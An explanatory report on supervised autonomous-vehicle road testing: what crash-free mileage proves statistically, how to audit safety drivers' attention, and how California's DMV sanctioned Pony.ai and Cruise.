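This problem is smaller among test fleets, because their developers should learn of nearly every crash. But fleets differ in size, mileage and the roads they use, and NHTSA does not adjust its counts for these differences. Companies have also sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct these errors.

### What a clean record proves

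Many test fleets are small enough to go for months without a serious crash. A simple calculation shows how much such a record proves.

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The probability of having none in *n* miles is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

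**e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, and r is approximately 3/n**

This is the 95% upper bound on the crash rate. If the true rate were higher, a fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a crash.

California requires at least 50,000 supervised miles for most cars before driverless testing. If a fleet drives that far without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is three per 50,000 miles, or about one per 16,700. The clean record is good evidence that the fleet crashes less often than that, but it doesn't show whether the fleet would crash every 20,000 miles or every 20 million.

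The table compares the bound with RAND's 2013 figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers.

| Miles without an injury | Highest injury rate still plausible | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | One per 16,700 miles | 78 times as high |
| 500,000 | One per 167,000 miles | 8 times as high |
| 3.9 million | One per 1.3 million miles | The same |

For deaths, which are far rarer, the same formula gives RAND's figure of about 275 million miles without a death. Updating the human figures, which are more than a decade old, would not make the shorter tests adequate. Even if the human injury rate per mile had doubled since then, 50,000 miles without an injury would still be compatible with a rate 39 times that doubled rate.

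The comparison is also imperfect because a national average includes drunk drivers, bad weather and every type of road. A test fleet that drives only by day in one district should do better than that average. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets at the same times and count injuries the same way for both.

The calculation assumes that the fleet's crash rate stays constant, but the rate may change if the developer changes the software. If the developer installed a substantially new version halfway through the 50,000 miles, only the last 25,000 miles would apply to it, and the bound would rise to one crash per 8,300 miles.

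More importantly, the bound describes the car and its supervisor together. If the supervisor prevents nine out of ten crashes, 50,000 miles without a crash is compatible with a car that would crash once every 1,670 miles without the supervisor.

One crash would raise the upper bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from one per 16,700 miles to one per 10,500. But the report of that crash may be far more informative than the count, because it can prove that a particular defect exists. The Tempe crash, for example, was enough to establish that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's previous positions whenever it reclassified her. NHTSA uses the reports to find crashes that deserve an investigation, which can lead to a recall. Reports are therefore much better evidence that a system is unsafe than that it is safe.

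### Can reporting discourage takeovers?

Publishing takeover counts might make the tests more dangerous. A company competing for investors and permits wants fewer takeovers than its rivals, and the quickest way to reduce the count is for supervisors to wait and see whether the car can handle the situation. Even without instructions from managers, some supervisors will learn to hesitate if they have to justify each takeover to an engineer at the end of the shift.

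Hesitation can use up most of the time a supervisor has to react. On the Volvo test track, drivers who trusted the automation typically started steering only 0.8 seconds later than those who did not, but all the crashes were in the trusting group. A cautious supervisor who waited an extra 0.8 seconds to keep a takeover out of the company's figures would react as late as the trusting drivers did.

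California's switch from reporting disengagements to reporting system failures should reduce this pressure. If a supervisor brakes early for a pedestrian when the car was already slowing down, the developer has no failure to report. But a takeover makes it harder to tell what the car would have done. A developer's figures will therefore still count some cautious takeovers as failures if it reports every doubtful case, and will omit some real failures if it reports none of them.

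Another remedy is to give the counts only to the regulator. This would prevent newspapers from ranking companies, and developers might report more candidly. It would not remove the pressure entirely, because a developer that applies to test without a supervisor must tell the DMV about the past year's failures. Confidentiality would also prevent people who share the road with test cars from checking whether the regulator acts on what it learns. California takes a middle course by letting developers mark trade secrets as confidential, but the state may have to release the rest under its public records law.

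Defenders of publication can reply that a developer has far more to lose from a death than from a poor ranking. Uber stopped testing for nine months after Tempe, and no table of disengagements has hurt a company that much. Companies may also face penalties for withholding reports. These risks give a developer's management good reason to want supervisors to take over early. They may have less influence on a supervisor in the car, who can probably wait without incident on any given day but will certainly have to explain a takeover.

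A regulator could weaken the incentive by asking developers to report how much time remained before a likely collision when the supervisor took over. Developers would have to estimate this, and the estimates would sometimes be wrong. But a company's record on that measure would be better if its supervisors took over early than if they waited until the last moment.

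## How can a supervisor's performance be checked?

Takeover reports describe the failures that supervisors catch. To learn how many they miss, somebody has to check the supervisors themselves.

Koopman and Osyk treat good supervision as a claim that a developer must back with evidence, not something it can assume because a trained person is in the seat. Koopman's announcement of their paper, *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), lists three things that a credible safety case should show:

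- the supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time
- the supervisor handles the failure adequately
- the system's failures are of a kind and frequency that a human can supervise

Each claim needs its own evidence. A cabin camera can support only the first, since an alert supervisor may still swerve into a cyclist. Practice takeovers on a closed course provide evidence about the second. The third depends on the car, because no supervisor can reliably prevent a crash if the car sometimes veers into oncoming traffic and leaves half a second to react.

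Evidence of a supervisor's performance also goes out of date as the system matures. Koopman and Osyk expect the most dangerous period to come in the middle of development, when the car still fails often enough to need a supervisor but too rarely to keep her alert. Developers should therefore tighten supervision as the system moves from immature to moderately mature, although they may be tempted to relax it.

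### Cameras in the cabin

A camera can track where a supervisor's eyes point, how long they stay there and whether they are closing. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) calls this the behavioural approach. Other systems use physiological signals or infer the driver's state from the car's movement. Movement alone reveals little about a supervisor, because a test car steers itself and won't weave when she gets drowsy. The paper's system combines sensor data about the driver and the vehicle into one measure of attention, which could trigger a warning.

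Gaze tracking would have shown that the Tempe supervisor was looking away from the road. It is much weaker evidence that a supervisor who faces forward is ready to intervene. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track had their eyes on the road but expected the car to act. Gaze tracking will also miss a supervisor who is daydreaming while facing forward.

Cameras can also wrongly flag a supervisor as inattentive when she looks down a side street, which is part of her job. Suppose, for illustration, that she is inattentive in 1% of ten-second intervals, and that the camera flags 95% of those intervals and 2% of the others. In 10,000 intervals, it would flag 95 real lapses and 198 false ones. A developer that counted every flag as a lapse would record 293 lapses when there were only 100. The developer therefore needs people to review the flags, and they will probably cost more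 than the cameras.

### Reviewing the recordings

Reviewers who watch footage of the cabin and the road side by side can tell whether a supervisor is glancing at a side street or a phone. They should choose the footage at random rather than wait for reports of violations, as Uber's managers mostly did. The supervisor in the Tempe recording looked down for 34% of the trip, so a reviewer who checked ten random moments would have had a 98% chance of seeing her do so at least once.

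To measure a supervisor's miss rate, reviewers have to search the road recordings for failures that needed intervention, then see whether the supervisor acted. Cabin footage measures inattention, which differs from the miss rate because a supervisor can look away for three seconds on an empty road without missing anything.

*Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), a blog post, argues that developers should count the times a supervisor should have intervened but didn't, and calls disengagements "exactly the wrong metric". It suggests looking for times the car ran a stop sign, strayed into a bike lane, failed to yield to a pedestrian or passed a cyclist too closely, even if nobody was hurt. Reviewers can also judge the takeovers themselves, since a supervisor who swerved into the next lane without checking her blind spot may have avoided a crash only by luck.

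Suppose reviewers find 200 failures that needed intervention, and the supervisors missed six. The estimated miss rate is 3%, though the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. The estimate will be too low if reviewers overlook the same subtle failures that supervisors do. This method takes more work than sampling the cabin footage because reviewers have to search whole drives, although software can pick out likely events such as close passes.

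### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a reviewer checks a supervisor at *n* randomly chosen moments and finds no lapse. If her true lapse rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5%, as in the earlier calculation for miles without a crash, gives the number of clean checks that would support a lapse rate below *p* at 95% confidence:

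**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up**

| Claim about the lapse rate | Clean checks needed | Footage to watch, in ten-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| Below 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours 19 minutes |

Even a small developer can review 50 minutes of footage. It may need to review more to be fair, because requiring a perfect record fails many good supervisors. A supervisor who lapses at one moment in 200 comfortably meets a 1% target, but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 checks without a lapse. The developer can allow one lapse if it makes 473 checks instead.

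Checks taken from a single shift are not independent, because the supervisor's sleep the night before, the roads she drives, and whether her phone is beside her stay much the same throughout. For example, a supervisor who watches perfectly on nine shifts out of ten and looks at her phone for half of the tenth has an overall lapse rate of 5%. An auditor who takes all 299 checks from one randomly chosen shift has a 90% chance of missing her lapses, but is almost certain to catch one by taking a single check from each of 299 shifts.

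Most audits would fall between these extremes, with several checks per shift. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering with an approximate formula:

**effective number of checks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here *m* is the number of checks per shift and *ρ* is the correlation between checks on the same shift. If an auditor makes 300 checks, ten per shift, and the correlation is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 81 independent checks. If the auditor found no lapses, the result would support a lapse rate below about 4%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent checks would support. The auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a record without lapses, so the safest plan is to spread the checks over as many shifts as possible.

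An average can also hide one very bad supervisor. If 49 supervisors never look away and one looks down 34% of the time, the fleet's lapse rate is about 0.7%, which meets a 1% target. Checking all 50 individually to that standard would take 14,950 clips, or about 42 hours of footage. Checking each supervisor a few dozen times and pooling the results to assess the fleet would need less footage, and would be enough to expose someone like the Tempe supervisor.

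### A colleague in the car or on a screen

A second person in the car can notice a phone outside the camera's view and speak up immediately. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to SAE International, recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. In its best practice for test drivers, AVSC (2019) calls for clearly divided roles, so that one person can concentrate on safety while the other takes notes and monitors the equipment.

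Putting a second person in the vehicle costs another salary, and the colleague may also become complacent or start a conversation. AVSC therefore limits talk to the safe operation of the vehicle and bans both people from using personal devices while the automation is driving. Somebody must also record what the colleague sees for it to serve as a measurement, and the colleague may not want to report a friend.

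AVSC recommends two people only for early testing, so developers can remove the second person at about the time when the supervisor's attention is more likely to wander. AVSC recognises this danger and says that electronic monitoring may become more important as failures become rarer. But a camera would then have to replace a colleague who could ask the supervisor whether she had seen a cyclist.

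Live remote monitoring is cheaper, because one person can watch several cabins. The monitor can call a supervisor who has been looking at her phone for ten seconds, but can do little to prevent a collision with a pedestrian three seconds away. Watching video of people who nearly always behave well is also the sort of job that people do badly. Software that alerts the monitor to long glances away from the road would help, though it would make the errors described above.

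### Limits on shifts

Limiting time at the wheel can prevent some of the decline in a supervisor's performance, although it doesn't measure that performance. There is little agreement on the right limit. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated operation, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. *Road Testing Safety Metrics* suggests that supervisors may need shifts of only 30 minutes, and asks companies with two-hour shifts whether they have data to justify them.

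The European Union allows airport security staff to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which adds that little is known about how performance changes over time. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster.

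A developer could test whether lapses become more common later in a shift by comparing clips of its own supervisors from early and late in their shifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of clips showing a lapse, it would need about 2,300 independent clips from each period. If the car already carries two trained people, they can swap seats, so shorter spells of supervising need not double the payroll.

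Tiredness at the start of a shift is a separate problem, which British rail companies have tried to detect by asking staff. In *Colas Rail alertness assessment*, published by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, Colas explains that its staff can declare whether they are fit when they report for duty, but that it also checks on them later because alertness can change. RSSB's *Direct Rail Services (NTS)* describes a trial in which a duty manager talked train crew through an assessment by telephone. Such a call takes few resources, but a test driver would need to park first.

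### Probes

A probe gives the most direct evidence of whether a supervisor responds, because the tester knows exactly when the failure began. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used one in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car headed without warning towards a side collision with a motorcycle, which only the driver could prevent. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that participants could not learn where to look.

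The test was safe because the motorcycle was simulated. But the car failed in every automated trial, whereas a real supervisor might wait a week for a failure. So the design is better for studying how people intervene than for finding out whether they are still watching after 40 uneventful hours.

AVSC says that developers should never inject faults on public roads. It recommends practising with injected faults on closed courses or in simulators. It also recommends frequent exercises, at random times, that test the supervisor's responses and teach her to notice when her attention drifts. A supervisor on a closed course knows that something is about to happen, so a good result there shows that she can take over, but not that she is alert in ordinary traffic.

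Less risky tests might work on public roads. A developer could park a marked van along the route and ask supervisors to press a button when they see it, while the car drives normally. This would test whether supervisors notice things outside the car, but not whether they can recognise and correct a mistake by the software. A supervisor looking for vans might also pay less attention to pedestrians.

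### What airports have learned from probes

Airports have long tested screeners during real work with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

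In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these probes, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About one bag image in 34 contained a fake. They wanted to know how many probes it takes to distinguish good screeners from bad ones, so they measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people rather than chance.

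| Reliability | What such a score is good enough for | Probes per screener in the first half-year | Probes per screener in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about an individual | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Preferred for decisions about an individual | 357 | 728 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 probes per half-year. By the last half-year, the required number had doubled to 728 because nearly all screeners were scoring well and differed little, and none of them saw that many. They may have become better at the job or may have learned to recognise the stock images, and the data could not separate the two. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

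The probe scores predicted performance with real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught about 79% of these attempts. A screener whose probe score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a probe score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance of finding a bomb.

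Some of the fake threats used to test baggage screeners are too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A test-car probe could have the same problem if supervisors learned what the company's dummies look like or where it tends to put them.

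Probes might also make supervisors more attentive, because they make targets less rare and give people feedback. This resembles the one remedy that improved detection in the laboratory studies of rare targets.

It would be much harder to collect enough data on them. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, accurately described how reliability changes with the number of probes:

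**new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here *r* is the old reliability and *k* is the new number of probes divided by the old number. Suppose a supervisor faces six probes a month on a closed course, or 36 in half a year. If supervisors' scores varied as screeners' did in the first half-year, *k* would be 36/93 and the reliability would be about 0.47. More than half of the variation between supervisors' scores would be due to chance. A developer could still pool the results to judge its whole fleet, but it should not dismiss anyone for a low score.

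Buser and colleagues warn against replacing covert tests with probes, partly because a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. The equivalent danger in a car is that a supervisor mistakes a real failure for a drill, so she should respond to both by taking over.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

AVSC asks for more than California's regulation does. Its best practice, whose contributors included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's testing group, calls for "some type of driver state monitoring and recording". If the monitoring system does not warn the supervisor in real time, the company should periodically review the data to assess her attention to the road. Supervisors must pass written and closed-course tests before driving on public roads, and should later have their skills retested.

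AVSC does not say how often to review the data, how much to sample or what lapse rate is acceptable, so a company could claim to follow its guidance after reviewing one clip a year. This flexibility may have helped competitors with different cars agree on a text, and AVSC expects states to use that text to decide what to ask developers.

In December 2020, SAE International incorporated AVSC's content into a broader guide to road testing, *J3018* (2020). This version is a "Recommended Practice", which is a higher status than the previous version's "Information Report". It covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 with a supervisor inside the vehicle, but not remote driving.

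The British guide, PAS 1884, does include supervisors outside the vehicle if they can see it. According to *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, a description of the guide by the standards body BSI, it covers selection, training, skills tests, refresher courses, performance records and monitoring by the organisation responsible for the trial. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* explains that PAS 1881, a companion specification for safety cases, deals with whether supervisors can intervene well enough, both in emergencies and before danger develops, to count as a safety measure. This is close to Koopman and Osyk's position.

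### Who should do the checking?

A developer can audit its own supervisors cheaply because it already has the footage and knows what the car was meant to do. But it has an incentive to overlook lapses, since each one it finds could delay its tests. A contractor is less affected by test delays, but the developer chooses and pays it, and a contractor that finds many lapses may not be hired again. A regulator has neither conflict of interest, but it may lack the staff and expertise to interpret hours of footage.

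Dividing the work could address these weaknesses. After each month's driving, the regulator could choose random times from the vehicle logs and require the matching footage, so the developer would not know in advance which moments would be checked. A contractor could score the clips, and the regulator could rescore a small sample. Missing clips should count as lapses unless there is a good explanation, because otherwise the developer could benefit from a faulty camera.

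No road regulator appears to require probes or random audits of supervisors' attention. California's 2026 regulation requires neither, and the American and British standards are voluntary. In aviation security, by contrast, many countries require airports to use threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

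### Privacy, blame and honest reports

Supervisors have good reasons to be wary of these checks. A cabin camera records someone's face for a whole working day, and an employer could use the footage to discipline her for complaining or yawning. Reviewing random samples is less intrusive than continuous viewing. A developer could also use the footage only for safety and delete whatever it does not need for an audit or investigation.

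The job is also difficult. *Road Testing Safety Metrics* says that it is exceptionally boring when things go well, and that supervisors are under pressure to collect data while keeping everyone safe. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers and found that they bear risks passed down from the rest of the industry and have limited opportunities to develop in their jobs. If a company's schedule leaves no time for breaks and an audit records only the supervisor's lapses, she will be blamed for lapses that the schedule caused.

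Punishment also encourages supervisors to hide lapses, especially under a policy like Uber's, which prescribed dismissal for using a phone. Railways have a similar problem with tiredness. *Fatigue*, a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, examines why staff report themselves fit for duty when they may not be. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, says in its guidance that staff who are too fatigued to work should report it, but few will do so if it costs them a day's pay.

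Non-punitive reporting is useful because supervisors know about lapses that no camera can detect. Only the supervisor can report that she was looking at a junction but thinking about something else, and did not notice the cyclist the car stopped for. If several supervisors report such lapses on the same quiet stretch of road, the developer can move the rest break or change the route.

Complete immunity would go too far, because it would protect a supervisor who streams television on every shift. A developer could promise not to punish honest lapses that supervisors report themselves, while still removing people who deliberately or repeatedly ignore the road. These cases will sometimes be hard to tell apart, and supervisors will believe the promise only if the developer keeps it after an embarrassing incident.

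## When do failures cost a developer its permit?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict, suspend or revoke a developer's test permit, but the state's rules set no number of crashes or system failures at which it must do so. The DMV must usually decide whether the testing poses an unreasonable risk. Pony.ai lost a permit in 2022 because of its supervisors' driving records. Cruise lost two permits in 2023 after a crash that, according to the DMV, the company had not fully described.

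### The range of sanctions

The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 let it respond to a problem in several ways.

| Measure | When the DMV can use it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary information notice | After any incident | Make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time |
| Request for information | After an incident that involved a violation, unapproved operation or unreasonable risk | Supply everything the DMV asks for |
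| Restriction | When an incident does not call for a full suspension | Run fewer cars, in a smaller area or for fewer hours, or put a person in the vehicle |
| Suspension or revocation on 15 days' notice | After a violation, a lapse in insurance, a failure to answer the DMV, or a finding of unreasonable risk | Stop testing |
| Immediate restriction, suspension or revocation | When testing poses an "imminent hazard" | Comply at once |
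| Refusal to renew | After a violation or a finding of unreasonable risk | Stop testing when the permit expires |

The DMV can send a developer a preliminary notice about an incident it learned of from the public or an online video, and can ask the developer to identify every incident of the same type. If the man at the kerb in the imaginary drive complained, the DMV could ask for the recording and for similar cases, even if the developer had reported none of them.

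Restrictions let the DMV deal with a problem without closing a whole test programme. Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the new enforcement tools. If a fleet keeps failing in the rain, for example, the DMV can confine it to dry weather.

The DMV can also require a test driver or "support personnel" in the vehicle under certain conditions. In a driverless fleet, this would restore a human supervisor. A supervised fleet already has one, so the DMV could order a second person, which Uber provided after the Tempe crash. The list of restrictions is open-ended, so the DMV could presumably also order a cabin camera or shorter shifts, which it does not require for ordinary test cars.

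The DMV must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which is an operating condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before anyone can finish investigating it. Otherwise, the DMV can choose whether to act, even when a developer has clearly broken the rules. If a developer's insurance lapses, for example, the regulation allows the DMV to suspend its permit but does not require suspension.

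A developer can demand a hearing within 60 days, before the DMV's director or the director's representative. To get a restriction lifted, it must submit data showing, to the DMV's satisfaction, that it has dealt with the problem, but to resume testing after a suspension, it must have "described how the deficiencies" have been addressed. Read literally, this makes a suspension easier to lift than a restriction, even though a suspension is the more serious sanction. The DMV may be stricter in practice, since in 2023 it told Cruise to demonstrate that it had corrected its deficiencies.

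### Pony.ai and its supervisors' records

Pony.ai, which develops automated vehicles in California and China, is the closest example of a company losing a permit over checks on its supervisors. In May 2022, while reviewing the company's application to renew its permit for supervised testing, the California DMV found "numerous violations" on the driving records of active supervisors and revoked the permit immediately (UPI, 2022). Pony.ai said the DMV had objected to three people. The company had 71 supervisors for 41 test vehicles, according to *California DMV suspends another Pony.ai test permit* (Wessling, 2022).

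Pony.ai replied that it had driven more than 6.8 million autonomous miles without an injury. By the formula for a clean record, the upper bound on its injury rate would be about one per 2.3 million miles, lower than RAND's figure of one per 1.3 million for human drivers. But the company reported this record itself, and it probably included miles in China. The record was also not evidence that the company was still choosing its supervisors properly.

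The DMV's complaint was that Pony.ai had failed to monitor its supervisors' driving records. Revoking the whole permit may still seem harsh, since the company could have removed three supervisors and continued with the other 68, but a company that overlooks violations the DMV can find in a routine renewal may be overlooking other things too. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV could restrict the permit instead. It might also have to give 15 days' notice, because a few traffic violations are hard to describe as an imminent hazard.

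The DMV could enforce this condition because it keeps driving records itself and did not have to rely on Pony.ai for the evidence. It has no comparable source of information about whether supervisors are paying attention.

On 28 October 2021 a Pony.ai car that was driving itself changed lanes in Fremont, California, then hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit on 19 November but left its supervised testing permit in force, according to the South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*. Pony.ai recalled the software the following March. The recall report, published by NHTSA, covers three units, all of which were estimated to have the defect.

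The DMV relied on Pony.ai's supervisors for six months before discovering that the company was not properly checking their records. Some of the violations may have been recent, but a regulator that responds to defective software by falling back on supervised testing has good reason to check the supervisors then, rather than wait for the next renewal.

### Cruise and the incomplete video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running cars in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) gave this account of the crash and what followed:

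- **2 October 2023:** Another vehicle struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, and moved about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.
- **3 October:** Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. The video shown at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that it had moved again.
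- **13 October:** The DMV received the full video. It had asked for the missing footage after hearing about the second movement from another government agency.
- **24 October:** The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing with immediate effect.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for commercial deployment on the same day. It reasoned that the cars might be unable to respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian, and that Cruise's omission had hindered the DMV's assessment of their safety. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also cites misrepresentation of safety information, which is a ground for suspension under the deployment rules. The 2026 rules for test permits don't list misrepresentation as a separate ground. If a developer misleads the DMV about a test car, the DMV has to show that the developer broke another rule or that the omission made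 the testing unreasonably risky.

The suspension had no fixed length, and under the order, requesting a hearing would not delay it. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulated Cruise, because its jurisdiction over automated vehicles overlaps with the DMV's, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

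Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October. The DMV's concern about the car might have been enough reason to suspend them, and the suspension might have come three weeks earlier.

No supervisor was in the car, so the crash is not evidence of how well supervisors work. A person in the driver's seat could have held the car still with the brake, but only if she had realised that somebody was underneath.

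The DMV's response is more relevant to supervised testing because it left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in force. The company could therefore keep testing under supervision on the day its driverless cars had to stop. Moving Cruise back to supervised testing was reasonable, but neither the order nor the statement mentions any check on whether its supervisors were fit to take over responsibility for the cars.

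The 2026 rules may have changed this result. If either type of test permit is suspended, they require the developer to "cease all testing" on public roads until it has explained its corrections. Taken literally, this would now require a company in Cruise's position to stop its supervised tests as well. The DMV might instead read the phrase as covering only tests under the suspended permit.

An incomplete account could be even harder to detect after a supervised crash, because the developer controls the footage of the cabin as well as the road. The developer could show a regulator the car failing to brake and leave out the supervisor looking at her phone.

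### Judgement or fixed thresholds?

The Cruise crash is a good argument for giving regulators discretion. Under a rule based on the number of crashes, it would have counted as one crash, which another driver had started. Few people drafting a threshold would have thought to include a car that stops correctly and then drives on with a pedestrian underneath. Discretion let the DMV act on what the manoeuvre revealed about the software without waiting for someone else to be hurt.

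Discretion also makes it hard for developers to know what will make them lose a permit. After Pony.ai's crash in Fremont, the South China Morning Post wrote that accidents were not uncommon in driverless testing and that it was unclear why this one had led to a suspension. Regulators with this much discretion can also treat similar companies differently. Arizona's governor, for example, suspended only Uber after the crash in Tempe.

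In California, sanctions can vary even when the breach is clear. Emergency officials can now order automated vehicles out of an area, and a company whose cars stay there may face a restriction or suspension "depending on the circumstances", according to Automotive Fleet.

California limits individual supervisors to one violation point but sets no equivalent limit for their employers. A fixed limit on a company's crashes would be easy to understand, cheap to apply, and harder for the company to avoid by lobbying.

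The difficulty is that test fleets have few crashes, so chance has a large effect on the count. Suppose a regulator suspends any fleet that reports three or more crashes in 100,000 miles. If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate, and *m* is the number of reports expected over that distance, the chance of suspension is:

**1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)**

The table applies this formula to an imaginary safe fleet and to one that crashes three times as often.

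| Fleet | Reports expected in 100,000 miles | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Safe fleet that reports every crash | 1 | 8% |
| Dangerous fleet that reports every crash | 3 | 58% |
| Dangerous fleet that reports half its crashes | 1.5 | 19% |

The rule would suspend about one in 12 safe fleets and fail to suspend about four in ten dangerous ones. A dangerous fleet that reported only half its crashes could cut its chance of suspension by two-thirds.

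Developers cannot easily hide a crash that sends someone to hospital. A fixed limit on system failures would be easier to evade because developers decide what counts as a failure. It would also add to the pressure on supervisors to delay takeovers.

Even when the regulator has discretion, a developer can still be tempted to conceal failures because it fears an unpredictable suspension. Suppose an honest report would lead to a one-month suspension, while concealment would lead to a 12-month suspension if the DMV discovered it. A developer that cared only about lost testing time would gain by concealing the failure whenever the chance of discovery was below one in 12. Heavier penalties for concealment would reduce the temptation, as would independent sources of information, such as the agency that told the DMV about the Cruise vehicle's second movement.

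Fixed triggers work best for events that a developer cannot easily hide or dispute. After a death, a state could automatically pause a fleet's testing until the regulator had seen all the recordings. It could also pause testing whenever a monthly report was overdue. A rise in system failures could automatically start a review instead of a suspension. The developer would then lose less by reporting failures honestly, and the regulator could consider whether the fleet had merely moved to harder roads.

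California's DMV must act on an imminent hazard once it decides that the hazard exists, but that decision can take time. Its "immediate" suspensions of Pony.ai's and Cruise's driverless permits each came 22 days after the company's crash. In Cruise's case, the DMV lacked the full video for part of that time, but then had it for 11 days before suspending the permit.

### Can the DMV review what it receives?

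The DMV found the violations by Pony.ai's supervisors during a renewal review, and it heard about the Cruise vehicle's second movement from another agency. Test permits last two years, so if the DMV checked supervisors' records only at renewal, a disqualified supervisor could keep working for almost that long unless her employer removed her.

The DMV has apparently rejected very few applications. *Rejected autonomous vehicle test permit applications* (Welsh, 2022) is a December 2022 request for every test-permit application the DMV had turned down. The DMV sent one document, from which Pony.ai had removed telephone numbers and insurance details, so Pony.ai may have been the only company rejected by then. The small number of rejections is weak evidence of a lenient review, however, because the DMV lets applicants correct deficiencies and some may withdraw before it decides.

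Its workload has grown since then. The 2026 rules require each developer that tests with supervisors to file three monthly reports, or 36 reports a year. California had issued 62 permits by the time of the NTSB's Tempe report. If it had that many developers testing with supervisors, it would receive 2,232 of these reports a year, as well as crash reports, police notices and safety cases.

Permit fees would not pay for much analysis. At the basic rate of $3,600 for two years, 62 developers would pay about $112,000 a year, perhaps enough for one employee. But the DMV can also draw on other money and outside experts.

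Developers submit the monthly reports as data files, so simple software could flag a missing report or a sudden rise in failures. Checking whether a developer had described a failure correctly would be harder to automate. Someone at the DMV would have to request the recordings and know enough about automated driving to interpret them.

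## Which tests escape the conditions?

A regulator can suspend or revoke a permit only if the developer needed one. California's conditions for supervised testing apply to companies that test an automated driving system with a person in the driver's seat. A developer can fall outside them by describing its system as driver assistance, by putting the supervisor elsewhere, or by testing in a state that requires less.

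### Level 2 in name

California requires no testing permit for a Level 2 system. To a pedestrian, a Level 2 car looks just like a Level 4 prototype under test, because in both a person watches while the car drives. The two differ in the developer's intent, which the developer itself declares.

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit, with an employee in each driver's seat. California law defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous because they still needed monitoring. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber then moved its test to Arizona, where it needed no permit.

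Uber's argument would have exempted almost every supervised test, since developers put supervisors in cars that cannot yet do without them. The California DMV addressed this argument in a regulation it adopted in 2026. A person's presence as a monitor does not affect whether a car counts as an autonomous test vehicle, and the definition of an autonomous vehicle includes one that is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. To decide whether a car qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news stories. For federal crash reports, NHTSA similarly describes an automated driving system by what it is meant to do "in its mature state".

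Under this text Uber would have needed a permit, because it was openly developing cars to drive without the people monitoring them. Its only remaining argument would be that the definition's opening sentence, like the statute behind it, still refers to a vehicle "capable of operating without" control or monitoring. A court might then have to decide whether the DMV can extend a law about what a vehicle can do to cover what its developer wants it to do eventually. The DMV has the better case, since a permit for supervised testing would have little use if it covered only cars that no longer needed supervision.

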